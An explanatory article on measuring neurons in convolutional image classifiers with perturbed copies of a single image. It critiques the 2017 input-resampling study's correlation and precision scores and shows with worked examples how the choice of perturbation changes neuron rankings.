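# Measuring neurons in image networks with perturbed copies of one image, and how the perturbations can distort the result

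## What is a perturbed set of images, and why measure neurons on one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "car" or "person". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are made of stacked layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, using weights learned from labelled pictures. Such a network can contain thousands of internal units, called neurons, and its output alone doesn't show which of them a particular decision depended on.

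A perturbed set is a collection of altered copies of one image, such as a hundred copies of a photograph, each with different grain added. Researchers run the network on every copy and look for neurons whose values rise and fall with the output, since these neurons may help explain the network's decision. The technique takes little compute and needs only one photograph, but researchers have to choose how to alter the copies, and a different choice may give a different list of neurons.

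### Neurons, channels and activations

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A further step usually replaces negative sums with zero. The results form a new grid, which researchers call a channel or feature map. In a convolutional layer, "neuron" usually means one whole channel, and its activation for an image is that grid.

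A neuron whose two-by-two filter has −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column detects vertical edges. In this example, its input is a picture four pixels wide and four high, dark on the left (every pixel 0) and bright on the right (every pixel 1). The products of the filter's weights and the pixels under them add up to 0 over an evenly lit patch and 2 over the boundary. The filter fits in nine positions, so the activation is a three-by-three grid in which each row is 0, 2, 0.

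Most scores for ranking neurons need one number per image, so the researcher has to shrink the grid. Taking the mean, taking the maximum and reading off a single position are all reasonable, and they disagree even here:

| Picture | Mean | Maximum | Centre position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge moved one pixel to the right | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower half covered in even grey (0.5) | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |

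The neuron reacts to neither change if we measure it by its maximum, but to both if we measure it by its value at the centre. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) summed each grid over all its positions, while *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) took the mean. The sum and the mean give the same correlation, because dividing every value by a constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

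Real layers are much larger. The eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus trained takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters in its first layer. A pooling step in that layer then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. The last convolutional stage passes on 256 grids of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers, to layers in which each neuron holds a single number. A final step called softmax converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. The "network output" in a ranking is whichever of these final numbers the researcher wants to explain, usually the score or the probability of one class. The choice matters a little because a probability already close to 1 can hardly rise, even if the score behind it does.

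Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of networks, uses it for single elements of a feature map. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for individual weights, which are connections between units. Two papers about "important neurons" may therefore not be ranking the same kind of object.

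### The procedure in four steps

1. Choose the image whose classification needs explaining, and the output to explain.
2. Make *n* altered copies of it.
3. Run the network on every copy, and record the output and each neuron's activation, reduced to one number.
4. Compute a score for each neuron from its recorded values, and sort the neurons by score.

Step 3 produces a table with one row per copy, one column per neuron and a last column for the output. With 100 copies and a layer of 256 channels, the table holds 25,600 activations and 100 outputs. A common score in step 4 is the absolute correlation between a neuron's column and the output column. It equals 1 when the two columns have an exact linear relation, rising or falling, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) describe the method this way in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural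 Networks via Input Resampling*. The method needs one ordinary run of the network per copy, with no retraining and no access to gradients (the rates at which the output changes as internal values change).

### Type and strength of perturbation

A perturbation's type is the kind of change it makes to the image. Most types resemble effects in ordinary photography. Pixel noise looks like the grain in a photo taken in the dark, missed focus causes blur, and a thumb over the lens causes occlusion. Dimming the room lamp changes the brightness, and tilting the camera rotates the scene.

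Strength is how much a perturbation alters the image. For noise it is the standard deviation of the random numbers, for blur the width of the smoothing, for occlusion the share of the picture covered, and for rotation the angle. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) defines a perturbation as an operation with intensity σ that leaves a pixel unchanged when σ is zero. In the paper's Gaussian blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. In its fade to black, each pixel is multiplied by 1 − σ, so σ = 1 makes it black. The two scales have no common unit. Nor is it obvious which σ of blur equals a ten-degree rotation, so "the same strength" is ambiguous when a comparison involves two types of perturbation.

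The network also does not always receive the type of perturbation the researcher chose. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), the intended perturbation was faint Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.05) inside a small sliding window. The code then clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. But the images had already been normalised, which sets the average colour to zero and makes every darker-than-average pixel negative. Clipping raised all of those pixels to the average colour. This changed the image much more than the noise did, so the perturbation acted as a partial occlusion. The paper reports this, but an experimenter who missed it would have attributed the results to noise.

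### One photograph instead of many

An alternative is to use a collection of different photographs, which is better for some questions. Dalal and colleagues wanted to know what the hidden layers of crop, weed and flower classifiers represent about image backgrounds in general. They ran networks on small patches cut from many pictures, discarded the quarter of the channels in each layer that varied least, and ranked the rest by absolute correlation with the network's confidence. They kept the top 100, and then the 50 of those with the largest variance. In one layer of VGG16, a widely used network, this cut 256 channels to 50. The arithmetic is almost the same as on a perturbed set, but the rows of the table are patches from many pictures instead of altered copies of one image.

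Someone asking about a network's decision on a single image has reason to measure neurons on altered copies of that image instead of on different photographs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that features that matter globally may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa. Across different photographs of a plant, the network's confidence can rise because the plant is larger, the light is better or the background is more typical, and a neuron may track any of these. In copies of one photograph, these stay the same except where the alteration changes them.

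The correct label also stays the same. A slightly grainy photograph of a person is still a photograph of a person, so nobody has to label the copies, and any change in the output comes from the alteration. Räuker and colleagues note that methods that use a dataset to characterise neurons depend on how diverse its examples are and how good its labels are. The label stays the same only under mild changes, and what counts as mild depends on the subject, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9.

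In exchange, the researcher cannot learn how a neuron responds to variation that the copies do not contain. For the edge-detecting neuron above, brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the output, because the −1 and +1 weights cancel the change exactly. If the perturbed set contains only uniformly brightened copies, no correlation score could find this neuron, however heavily the classifier depends on edges. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example for a whole model. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", covering parts of a picture will not reveal why, since the tone is everywhere.

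Ren, Luo and Li (2026) argue more generally in *APEX* that altering an image can produce only some of the possible changes inside a network. When the change to the pixels is small, the change in a layer's activations is approximately the pixel change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, so it is limited to the changes that matrix can produce. These are typically a small part of the changes possible in that layer.

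They also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They deleted the pictures of one class and gave that class's label to a random half of the pictures in another class, so that two labels covered the same kind of picture. When they added increasing amounts of noise to the activations of networks trained on this data, predictions shifted steadily from one label to the other, but adding noise to the pictures produced no consistent shift. The set-up is artificial and concerns outputs rather than rankings of neurons, but it suggests that some of a network's internal organisation is hard to probe by perturbing the input.

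Altered copies can also introduce unwanted variation. A photograph with holes in it may well be out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the network was trained on. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that completely random masks could change a classifier's prediction even when most of the picture was still visible. If the output changes because the image is out of distribution, the change may not reflect anything about the object in the photograph.

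### From image regions to hidden neurons

Researchers first used altered copies of an image to score its regions. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A map of these probabilities shows where covering the picture lowers the probability most. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. Sliding-window perturbation is still in use, as the 2026 clipping case shows.

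The same experiment came close to measuring neurons in the way described above. For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. On the Pomeranian, both the channel and the classifier depended on the face. On a photograph of a car, the channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third photograph, the channel responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. So the most active channel in the layer could be a poor guide to the network's decision. Zeiler and Fergus compared the two sets of measurements, taken on the same altered copies, by eye and for only one channel per picture. They did not score the whole layer. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional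 Neural Networks* (2016) later defined "input modification" methods as those that change the input and then measure the output or the intermediate layers, which covers both measurements.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which uses random sampling instead of a sliding square and a regression instead of a map. LIME divides the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and makes copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output on each copy from which patches are present. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original and limits the number of patches to keep the result readable. The patches with large positive weights are the explanation. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) describe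 LIME's best-known demonstration, in which a classifier called a husky a wolf and the explanation highlighted the snow. The classifier had been trained on photographs in which wolves always stood in snow. They also warn that the nature of the perturbation is crucial for such methods, because a different perturbation yields a different map. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines how the division into patches affects LIME's explanations of scanned documents.

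An explanation of this kind identifies the snow in the picture, but not which neurons carry information about the snow through the network, which someone repairing the classifier would want to know. LIME can be adapted to neurons by keeping the altered copies and the recorded outputs, and replacing "which patches are present" with "how active each neuron is". In LIME, the experimenter decides which patches to cover, so a patch's effect on the output comes from a controlled experiment. But the experimenter doesn't set the neurons' activations, which change, like the output, because the picture changed.

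### Three meanings of an "important" neuron

A neuron can be important in several senses. Its activation may vary with the output over the perturbed set, which the activation-output correlation measures. Changing the neuron may change the output. Researchers test this property, called influence, by ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or an average. The neuron may also respond reliably to the object despite added grain or blur. A score called activation precision is meant to measure this reliability, and it is higher for neurons whose activation varies little from copy to copy.

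Four imaginary copies are enough to show how a neuron's correlation with the output, the effect of ablating it and its reliability can differ. Suppose the probability of "person" on them is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Neuron A has an activation of 5 every time, and the later layers rely on it heavily. Neuron B has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the later layers ignore it. B correlates perfectly with the output, but the output is falling because of another neuron that the noise happens to affect in the same way. A's correlation is undefined because its activation never varies. Yet ablating A badly damages the prediction, while ablating B changes nothing. A is also the more reliable of the two, although its steadiness doesn't prove that it responds to the person, since a neuron that responds to a plain border around the photograph would be just as steady.

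Researchers can also measure a neuron's influence without altering the picture. Fong and colleagues applied masks directly to the 528 channels of one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and searched for the smallest set of channels that kept the class score at its original level. In one example, 25 channels were enough. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) scores neurons for a single image with integrated gradients, which add up the slope of the class score as the activations move from a reference point to their actual values. Gradient methods are quick, but Räuker and colleagues caution that they rely on a local linear approximation and cannot directly give causal explanations. They say ablation can help establish a causal relationship.

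Chen and colleagues give one example of how much such measures can disagree. They ranked individual weights by size and again by how much accuracy the network lost without them. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. These weights are single connections, so the figure does not transfer to channels. The researchers also measured importance in three ways, and they do not assume that a unit important by one measure is important by the others.

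## How did the 2017 input-resampling study choose its important neurons?

The input-resampling study grew out of work on robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Konam's (2017) master's thesis, *Vision-Based Navigation and Deep-Learning Explanation for Autonomy*, describes a drone that flies forward until its camera detects a person, and then stops. The drone's user needs to know whether it stopped because of the person or because of something else in the scene. Konam proposed an algorithm called APPLE (Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation) to answer this. It ranks the neurons in each layer, traces the top ones back to patches of the picture, and uses a separate classifier to give each patch a label such as "head", "hand" or "foot".

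In *Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) kept the ranking and the tracing but scored the neurons on 50 noisy copies of the picture instead of the picture alone.

### The APPLE scores, which need only one image

Konam reasoned that a neuron can matter because it sends out a strong signal or because later neurons give its signal a large weight. He also thought that uneven values within a grid might indicate a neuron that detects changes in intensity, such as edges. He used these ideas to define four scores.

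| Score | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Activation matrix sum | Total of the values in the neuron's grid |
| Activation matrix variance | Spread of those values across the grid |
| Weight matrix sum | Total of the weights that the next layer applies to the neuron's grid |
| Weight matrix variance | Spread of those weights |

The edge detector from the previous section, whose grid had three rows of 0, 2, 0, has an activation sum of 6 and an activation variance of 0.89. The weight scores don't depend on the picture, so Konam first removes neurons that are inactive on it. Otherwise every picture would produce the same list. Another weakness of the weight sum is that positive and negative weights cancel. A neuron with outgoing weights of +5 and −5 gets a sum of 0, the same as a neuron whose outgoing weights are all 0, but its weight variance is 25.

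Lengerich and colleagues objected that these scores examine a single data point, and so can be sensitive to noise in a network powerful enough to overfit. They wanted neurons that stay important throughout a neighbourhood of the image, and took the idea of sampling that neighbourhood from LIME. They rejected LIME's simple model of the outputs because a deep network's predictions may curve too sharply for it to fit, and because the fitted model doesn't show an engineer how to improve the network.

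### Fifty noisy copies

To make each of the 50 copies, the researchers multiply each pixel value by a fresh random number drawn from 1 + N(0, 0.1), a bell curve centred on 1. The noise therefore grows with brightness. A pixel of 200 typically changes ten times as much as a pixel of 20, and a pixel of 0 never changes.

The strength of this noise depends on whether the 0.1 in N(0, 0.1) is the variance, as statisticians usually write it, or the standard deviation, as in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, a pixel of 200 typically changes by 20 grey levels, and about 0.3% of such pixels end up above 255, the brightest value an ordinary image file can hold. If 0.1 is the variance, the typical change is 63 levels, and about 19% end up above 255. The paper describes the noise as small, which fits the standard deviation reading better.

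Lengerich and colleagues also don't say what happened to values above 255. This matters little on the milder reading but quite a lot on the stronger one, because clipping can change an image more than the noise does, as it did in the sliding-window experiment in the previous section. They don't specify whether they applied the noise before or after subtracting the average colour, a usual preparation step for VGG-16, the network they used. If they applied it after, average-coloured pixels stay fixed instead of black ones. Anyone trying to reproduce the paper's figures would need the source code it links to in order to settle these points.

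### The correlation formula

Write zᵢ for a neuron's activation on copy *i*, oᵢ for the network output on that copy, and *n* for the number of copies. The activation-output correlation is

I = | n Σ zᵢoᵢ − (Σ zᵢ)(Σ oᵢ) | ÷ √( [ n Σ zᵢ² − (Σ zᵢ)² ] × [ n Σ oᵢ² − (Σ oᵢ)² ] )

with every sum running over the copies. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation coefficient without its sign. The top of the fraction is large when the neuron and the output depart from their averages together, and the bottom rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

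The formula treats zᵢ as one number, but the paper doesn't say how the researchers reduced each neuron's grid of values to one. They could have taken the mean or the maximum, or computed a correlation at every position and averaged the correlations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) states that it uses the mean. In *PCACE* (2021), Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman argue against both the mean and the maximum because each discards the range of values within the grid.

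PCACE also ranks neurons by correlation with the class score, but it uses many real images instead of altered copies of one. Casacuberta and colleagues took 500 training images of each digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each neuron in the first layer produces a 26 by 26 grid, or 676 numbers per image. They compress these with principal component analysis, which replaces many variables with a few that keep most of the variation. An algorithm then searches for the transformations of the compressed values and the class score that make the two correlate as strongly as possible. The method can therefore detect curved relationships that a Pearson correlation understates. It would be risky to use on a set of 50 perturbed copies, because such a flexible fit could find a strong correlation for almost any neuron by chance.

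The meaning of zᵢ is also ambiguous. Lengerich and colleagues define it as the neuron's value before negative sums are replaced with zero. If this definition is taken literally, a neuron with values of −5, −4 and −3 on three copies could correlate perfectly with the output even though it passes only zeros to the next layer. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the four older scores, uses the value after the replacement, which avoids the problem.

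### The precision formula

Mild noise leaves the correct label unchanged, so a perfect classifier would give the same output on every copy. By extension, the researchers argue, a neuron whose activation barely moves has probably picked up a feature that generalises. Since a neuron that never fires is also steady, they first discard neurons whose activation magnitude falls below a threshold λ, whose value the paper doesn't give. For the rest,

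I = (1 ÷ RC) Σₚ 1 ÷ [ Σᵢ zᵢ(p)² − (Σᵢ zᵢ(p))² ]

where *p* runs over the positions in a grid of R rows and C columns, and *i* over the copies.

The expression in square brackets should be a variance, but its first term is missing a factor of *n*. For activations of 4, 5 and 6, the printed expression gives 77 − 225 = −148. Multiplying the first term by *n* = 3 gives 231 − 225 = 6, and dividing by *n*² gives the correct variance, 0.67. The printed expression can never be positive for non-negative activations. A ranking based on it would mostly place neurons with larger activations higher. For example, activations of 40, 50 and 60 give −14,800, which ranks higher than −148 because its reciprocal is closer to zero.

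This is probably a typing error. The paper repeats it when restating the two APPLE variances, which Konam's thesis writes as "Var". The code may well compute an ordinary variance, and the rest of this section assumes it does.

Even the corrected formula can let one very steady position outweigh all the others, because it takes the reciprocal of the variance at each position before averaging. Suppose a neuron's grid has nine positions, with a variance of 1 at eight of them and 0.001 at the ninth. Its precision is 112. A neuron with a variance of 0.1 at all nine positions has a precision of only 10, although it is ten times steadier at eight of them. The noise makes very steady positions likely wherever a photograph is very dark. If the researchers applied the noise to raw pixels, a position that covers only black pixels has no variance, and the formula divides by zero.

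### Why precision depends on scale

Precision has a more serious problem, which would remain after every correction above. VGG-16's hidden neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose someone divides a neuron's incoming weights and constant offset by 10, so its activations on three copies fall from 4, 5 and 6 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. They then multiply by 10 every weight that the next layer applies to this neuron. The neuron's contribution to the next layer is the same as before, so the network gives the same output for every possible picture.

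However, the neuron's variance has fallen from 0.67 to 0.0067, so its precision has risen from 1.5 to 150. The neuron may have moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, even though the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

The APPLE scores have the same problem. The same rescaling divides the activation sum by 10 and the activation variance by 100, and multiplies the weight sum by 10 and the weight variance by 100. Only the correlation stays the same. So a neuron can have high precision because it is steady, or merely because its activations are small numbers. The threshold λ removes the smallest activations but doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the same arbitrary scale. Dividing each neuron's standard deviation by its mean activation would solve it. For the neuron above, that ratio is 0.16 before and after the rescaling.

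### From neurons to patches

The researchers take the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and use a deconvolutional network, a technique from Zeiler and Fergus, to find the part of the picture each one responded to. This network runs the classifier's operations backwards, starting from the chosen neuron's grid with every other activation in the layer set to zero. It undoes the pooling, sets negative values to zero and applies the filters in reverse to reconstruct the activity one layer down. It repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, and the region it reaches there is the neuron's patch.

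This step can introduce errors. Casacuberta and colleagues cite work showing that deconvolutional networks don't produce the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model, which is far simpler than VGG-16. A bad patch may therefore come from a bad ranking or from bad tracing, and the next experiment evaluates the rankings almost entirely by their patches.

### The experiment

Lengerich and colleagues trained VGG-16 to separate pictures with people from pictures without, using the INRIA person dataset. They examined convolutional layers 3 to 9 because patches from the first two layers were too small to train a classifier on, and those from layer 10 onwards covered most of the image.

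The researchers judged each score by localisation and accuracy, and reported both for the top 5 and the top 20 patches. Localisation is the share of selected patches that contain any pixels of a person, which they checked by eye for five test images. To measure accuracy, they trained a secondary classifier, a small network with three hidden layers, on the selected patches and tested it on held-out data.

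| Score | Localisation, top 5 | Localisation, top 20 | Accuracy, top 5 | Accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation precision | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| Activation-output correlation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.931 |
| Weight matrix variance | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.787 | 0.948 |
| Weight matrix sum | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Activation matrix variance | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.711 | 0.857 |
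| Activation matrix sum | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.734 | 0.862 |

### Did the patches land on the person?

Precision localises best in both columns, but the margins are tiny with the top 5 patches. Five patches from each of seven layers make 175 over the five images, so the gap between 0.96 for precision and 0.93 for correlation is only five or six patches. The top-20 figures are better evidence that the perturbed set helps, because the two scores that use it rank first and second, at 0.91 and 0.85, while the others reach at most 0.82. The paper gives no error bars for either column, and five photographs is a very small sample.

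The test is also lenient, because a patch passes if it includes any part of a person. One position in VGG-16's ninth layer can depend on a square of 76 by 76 pixels. For his own person classifier, Konam resized the INRIA pictures to 68 by 128. If the later study did the same, a ninth-layer patch can span the full width of the picture and would be unlikely to exclude a person standing in the middle.

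Konam, Quah and colleagues also picked neurons at random, a useful control that the input-resampling paper lacks. On 360 photographs of polar bears, dogs and people, using only layers 5 to 7, random neurons scored 0.54 for localisation, while neurons chosen by the four APPLE scores scored 0.91 to 0.93. So the measure distinguishes deliberately chosen neurons from random ones, but it hardly separates the APPLE scores from each other, even though they compute quite different things. Part of the gap between chosen and random neurons may come simply from avoiding inactive neurons.

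Some of the baseline figures need checking. Konam's thesis reports localisation of 0.94, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91 for the four APPLE scores, measured on ten photographs of polar bears with ready-made network weights. The input-resampling paper reports the same four values in the same order, but for five photographs of people and a network trained on INRIA. The match may be a coincidence. If the researchers instead reused the earlier figures, the top-5 localisation column compares scores measured on different photographs.

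A harder problem is that the localisation test scores a ranking on whether it finds the person, even if the network didn't use the person. Suppose the classifier had learned to recognise the pavements on which people tend to stand. A ranking that correctly identified the pavement neurons would score worse than one that wrongly pointed to the person. This is the case that matters to the drone's user. A milder version occurred in PCACE, where many of the neurons ranked highest for a digit responded to its edges, corners and surroundings instead of its overall shape.

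### Did the patches help a second classifier?

The correlation score did poorly on top-5 accuracy. At 0.705, it beat only one of the four APPLE scores, the weight sum. The three that beat it don't use the 50 copies, and the best of them, weight variance at 0.787, barely uses the image. Precision did far better, at 0.940.

The order changes with the top 20 patches. Weight variance is highest at 0.948, correlation is next at 0.931, and precision falls to 0.901. All the other scores improved when the secondary classifier had more patches to learn from. Perhaps precision's first five neurons per layer are excellent and the next fifteen are worse, or perhaps the accuracies vary a lot between training runs. It's impossible to tell which without repeated runs.

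The researchers also tracked accuracy during training. Patches chosen by precision gave higher accuracy than those chosen by correlation throughout. Early on, the small classifier trained on patches chosen by precision was even more accurate than the full network was on whole images, though the full network had overtaken it by the end. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that precision can be used to find neurons with generalisable features before the rest of the network has learned to use them. That may be right, but a small network usually learns faster than one with sixteen layers, so it might have led early with any reasonable patches. Training a small classifier on randomly chosen patches would have tested this.

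The APPLE paper gives some reason for suspicion here. Its secondary classifier, which named body parts, was correct for 61.4% of the patches from random neurons and for 61.0% to 69.7% of those from neurons chosen by the four APPLE scores. The paper describes this as unsurprising because "none" was a permitted label, so a patch of background could count as correct. The task differs from the one in the table above, but the result shows that a classifier's success on patches can be very weak evidence that the neurons were well chosen.

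### Do the two scores agree?

Lengerich and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare the list of neurons chosen by correlation with the list chosen by precision. The index is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of five that share three neurons have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. During training, the index rose roughly as the network's accuracy did. The researchers suggest that if the two scores disagree about a neuron, the network may be weighting that feature wrongly, and that finding such neurons could make training more efficient.

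Agreement between two scores doesn't validate either of them. The overlap could grow because the neurons that drive the output have also become the reliable ones, which is the paper's interpretation. It could also grow because fewer neurons remain active as training proceeds, leaving a smaller pool to choose from. Comparing the overlap with what would be expected by chance would help separate these explanations.

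The two scores are also hard to reconcile. Precision assumes that a perfect classifier gives the same output on every copy, but the correlation is undefined for such a classifier because an output that never varies makes the denominator zero. As a network becomes more robust to noise, the correlation depends on smaller and smaller fluctuations in its output, so it is least informative about the network's most confident decisions.

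### Did anyone show that the neurons influence the output?

In the abstract of their talk at a 2017 workshop on visualisation for deep learning, Lengerich and colleagues say they show that the correlation score selects neurons with large influence over the network's output. In the paper's method section, they make the weaker claim that the correlation "approximates" influence. They didn't test this in either experiment, because they never changed a neuron's activation. They also used one type of noise at one strength, so the results don't show whether blur, or noise half as strong, would have selected the same neurons.

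Konam and his colleagues were aware of part of this gap. His thesis lists measuring the drop in accuracy on perturbed images as future work, and the APPLE paper proposes blocking out important patches to see whether the class score changes. Both tests would show whether regions of the image mattered, but not whether a particular neuron did, because covering a patch changes the input to every neuron whose receptive field overlaps it.

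The study could have checked its selected neurons by removing them one at a time without much extra computation. With five neurons in each of seven layers, this takes 35 extra runs of the network per image, fewer than the 50 needed to rank them. Casacuberta and colleagues describe removing units one at a time as requiring too much computation, but that concern applies more to testing all 2,048 channels in layers 3 to 9 of VGG-16.

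Later researchers have carried out such tests on other rankings. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports an experiment that removed each channel in ResNet-50, another image classifier, one at a time and measured the loss of performance on a standard set of validation pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect. *NeurFlow* (2025) uses integrated gradients to rank the neurons in one layer by their importance to a chosen neuron in the next. Knocking out neurons with higher scores tended to change the chosen neuron's concept more.

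## What does the correlation measure, and how does the noise enter it?

Lengerich and colleagues used the activation-output correlation to approximate a neuron's influence. When the perturbations are small, a short derivation shows that the correlation approximates how closely the neuron and the output match in their sensitivity to each pixel, with each pixel weighted by how much the noise changes it. The experimenter sets those weights by choosing the noise.

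### Gradients and covariances

A gradient lists, for each pixel, the rate at which some quantity changes as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay fixed. If a neuron's activation rises by 0.3 when a pixel rises by 0.1, the entry for that pixel is 3. In a colour image, each pixel has three values, each with its own entry. The neuron's gradient is *a* and the output's gradient is *g*, both taken at the original image.

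The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together. It is the product of their deviations from their averages, averaged over all copies. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix *S* holds the covariances between pixels in the perturbation, with one row and one column per pixel, and doesn't depend on the network. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel, and the other entries show which pixels tend to brighten or darken together.

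### From small changes to a cosine

Let *e* be the list of changes to the pixels in one copy. If the changes are small, multiplying each by the matching sensitivity and adding up the products gives approximately the change in the neuron:

change in neuron ≈ a′e  and  change in output ≈ g′e

where a′e is shorthand for "multiply matching entries and add". The standard rules for weighted sums then give the variances and the covariance over the perturbed set:

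variance of neuron ≈ a′Sa,  variance of output ≈ g′Sg,  covariance ≈ a′Sg

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) uses the same linear rule to carry noise through a network one layer at a time. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so

I ≈ |a′Sg| ÷ √( a′Sa × g′Sg )

This is the absolute value of the cosine of an angle between the two gradients. If the pixels vary independently with the same variance, the angle is the ordinary one, so the value is 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the pixels vary independently but by different amounts, the angle is the ordinary one between the gradients after each entry is multiplied by that pixel's standard deviation. The experimenter chooses *S*, which sets how much each direction is stretched or shrunk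 before the angle is measured.

Doubling the noise in every pixel doesn't change the correlation, so while the approximation holds, the correlation depends on the type of perturbation but not its strength. Doubling the neuron's gradient doesn't change it either, so a neuron that barely responds can score as high as one that responds strongly. The formula doesn't include the connections from the neuron to the output, because both gradients describe responses to pixels.

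### Three perturbations of a two-pixel picture

Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 1.0 and 0.1. The network output is the first pixel plus twice the second, so its gradient is (1, 2). Neuron A reads only the first pixel and neuron B only the second, so their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Additive pixel noise adds an independent random number of the same typical size to each pixel. *S* is then proportional to the identity matrix, so the formula gives the ordinary cosine. The output's gradient has length √5, so A scores 1/√5, or 0.45, and B scores 2/√5, or 0.89.

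With multiplicative noise, which the 2017 study used, a pixel's standard deviation is proportional to its value, so the diagonal entries of *S* are proportional to the squared pixel values. Here the first pixel's standard deviation is ten times the second's. Rescaling turns the output's gradient from (1, 2) into (1, 0.2), so A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.20, which reverses their ranking even though the network and the picture are the same.

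A uniform brightness shift adds the same random number to both pixels, so every entry of *S* is the same. If the shift is *t*, each neuron changes by *t* and the output changes by 3*t*. Both neurons therefore score exactly 1, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

Preprocessing can reverse the order again. If the experimenter subtracts a mid-grey of 0.5 before applying the multiplicative noise, the pixels become 0.5 and −0.4. They then vary by similar amounts, and the rescaled gradient has entries of size 0.5 and 0.8.

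| Perturbation | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Additive pixel noise | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Multiplicative noise on raw pixels | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Multiplicative noise after subtracting 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Uniform brightness shift | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, which neuron comes first depends on whether noise is added before or after the mean is subtracted, which the 2017 paper does not specify. The example is linear, so every figure in the table is exact. The dependence on noise therefore comes from the definition of the correlation, and smaller perturbations would not remove it.

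### Perturbations with a single parameter

The problem with the brightness shift also applies to rotation, blur, contrast and fading to black, which each have only one adjustable number too. A small change in that number changes all the pixels according to one fixed pattern, *d*. For example, a small rotation brightens one side of each edge and darkens the other.

If *t* is the amount of movement along the pattern, the neuron changes by *t* × a′d and the output by *t* × g′d. Both changes are fixed multiples of *t*, so their correlation is 1 unless one of the multiples is zero. Almost every neuron that responds to the perturbation therefore gets the same top score, whether or not it has anything to do with the decision. A neuron that doesn't respond has zero variance, so its correlation is undefined.

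Software will still sort such a list, and the resulting "top five" will look as definite as any other. But one neuron may score 0.9998 and another 0.9993 only because the first responds slightly more linearly.

The small-perturbation formula doesn't apply when the output is at a peak or trough at the original picture. Suppose the probability of "person" is highest when the photograph is upright and falls equally as it tilts left or right. The output then has no slope at the original picture, and a neuron whose activation rises steadily from left tilt to right tilt would have a correlation of 0 with the output.

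Adding parameters reduces the problem gradually. If a perturbation has *k* independent parameters and the gradients point in random directions relative to it, the typical correlation between an unrelated neuron and the output is about 1/√k. This is 0.71 for two parameters, such as brightness and contrast, and below 0.003 for independent noise on the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture. Estimating a correlation from 50 copies adds a random error of about 0.14, which is much larger than 0.003 but much smaller than 0.71. So a correlation of 0.7 is quite striking with independent pixel noise, but with two parameters it is about what an unrelated neuron would typically show.

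### Why pixel noise contains so much fine detail

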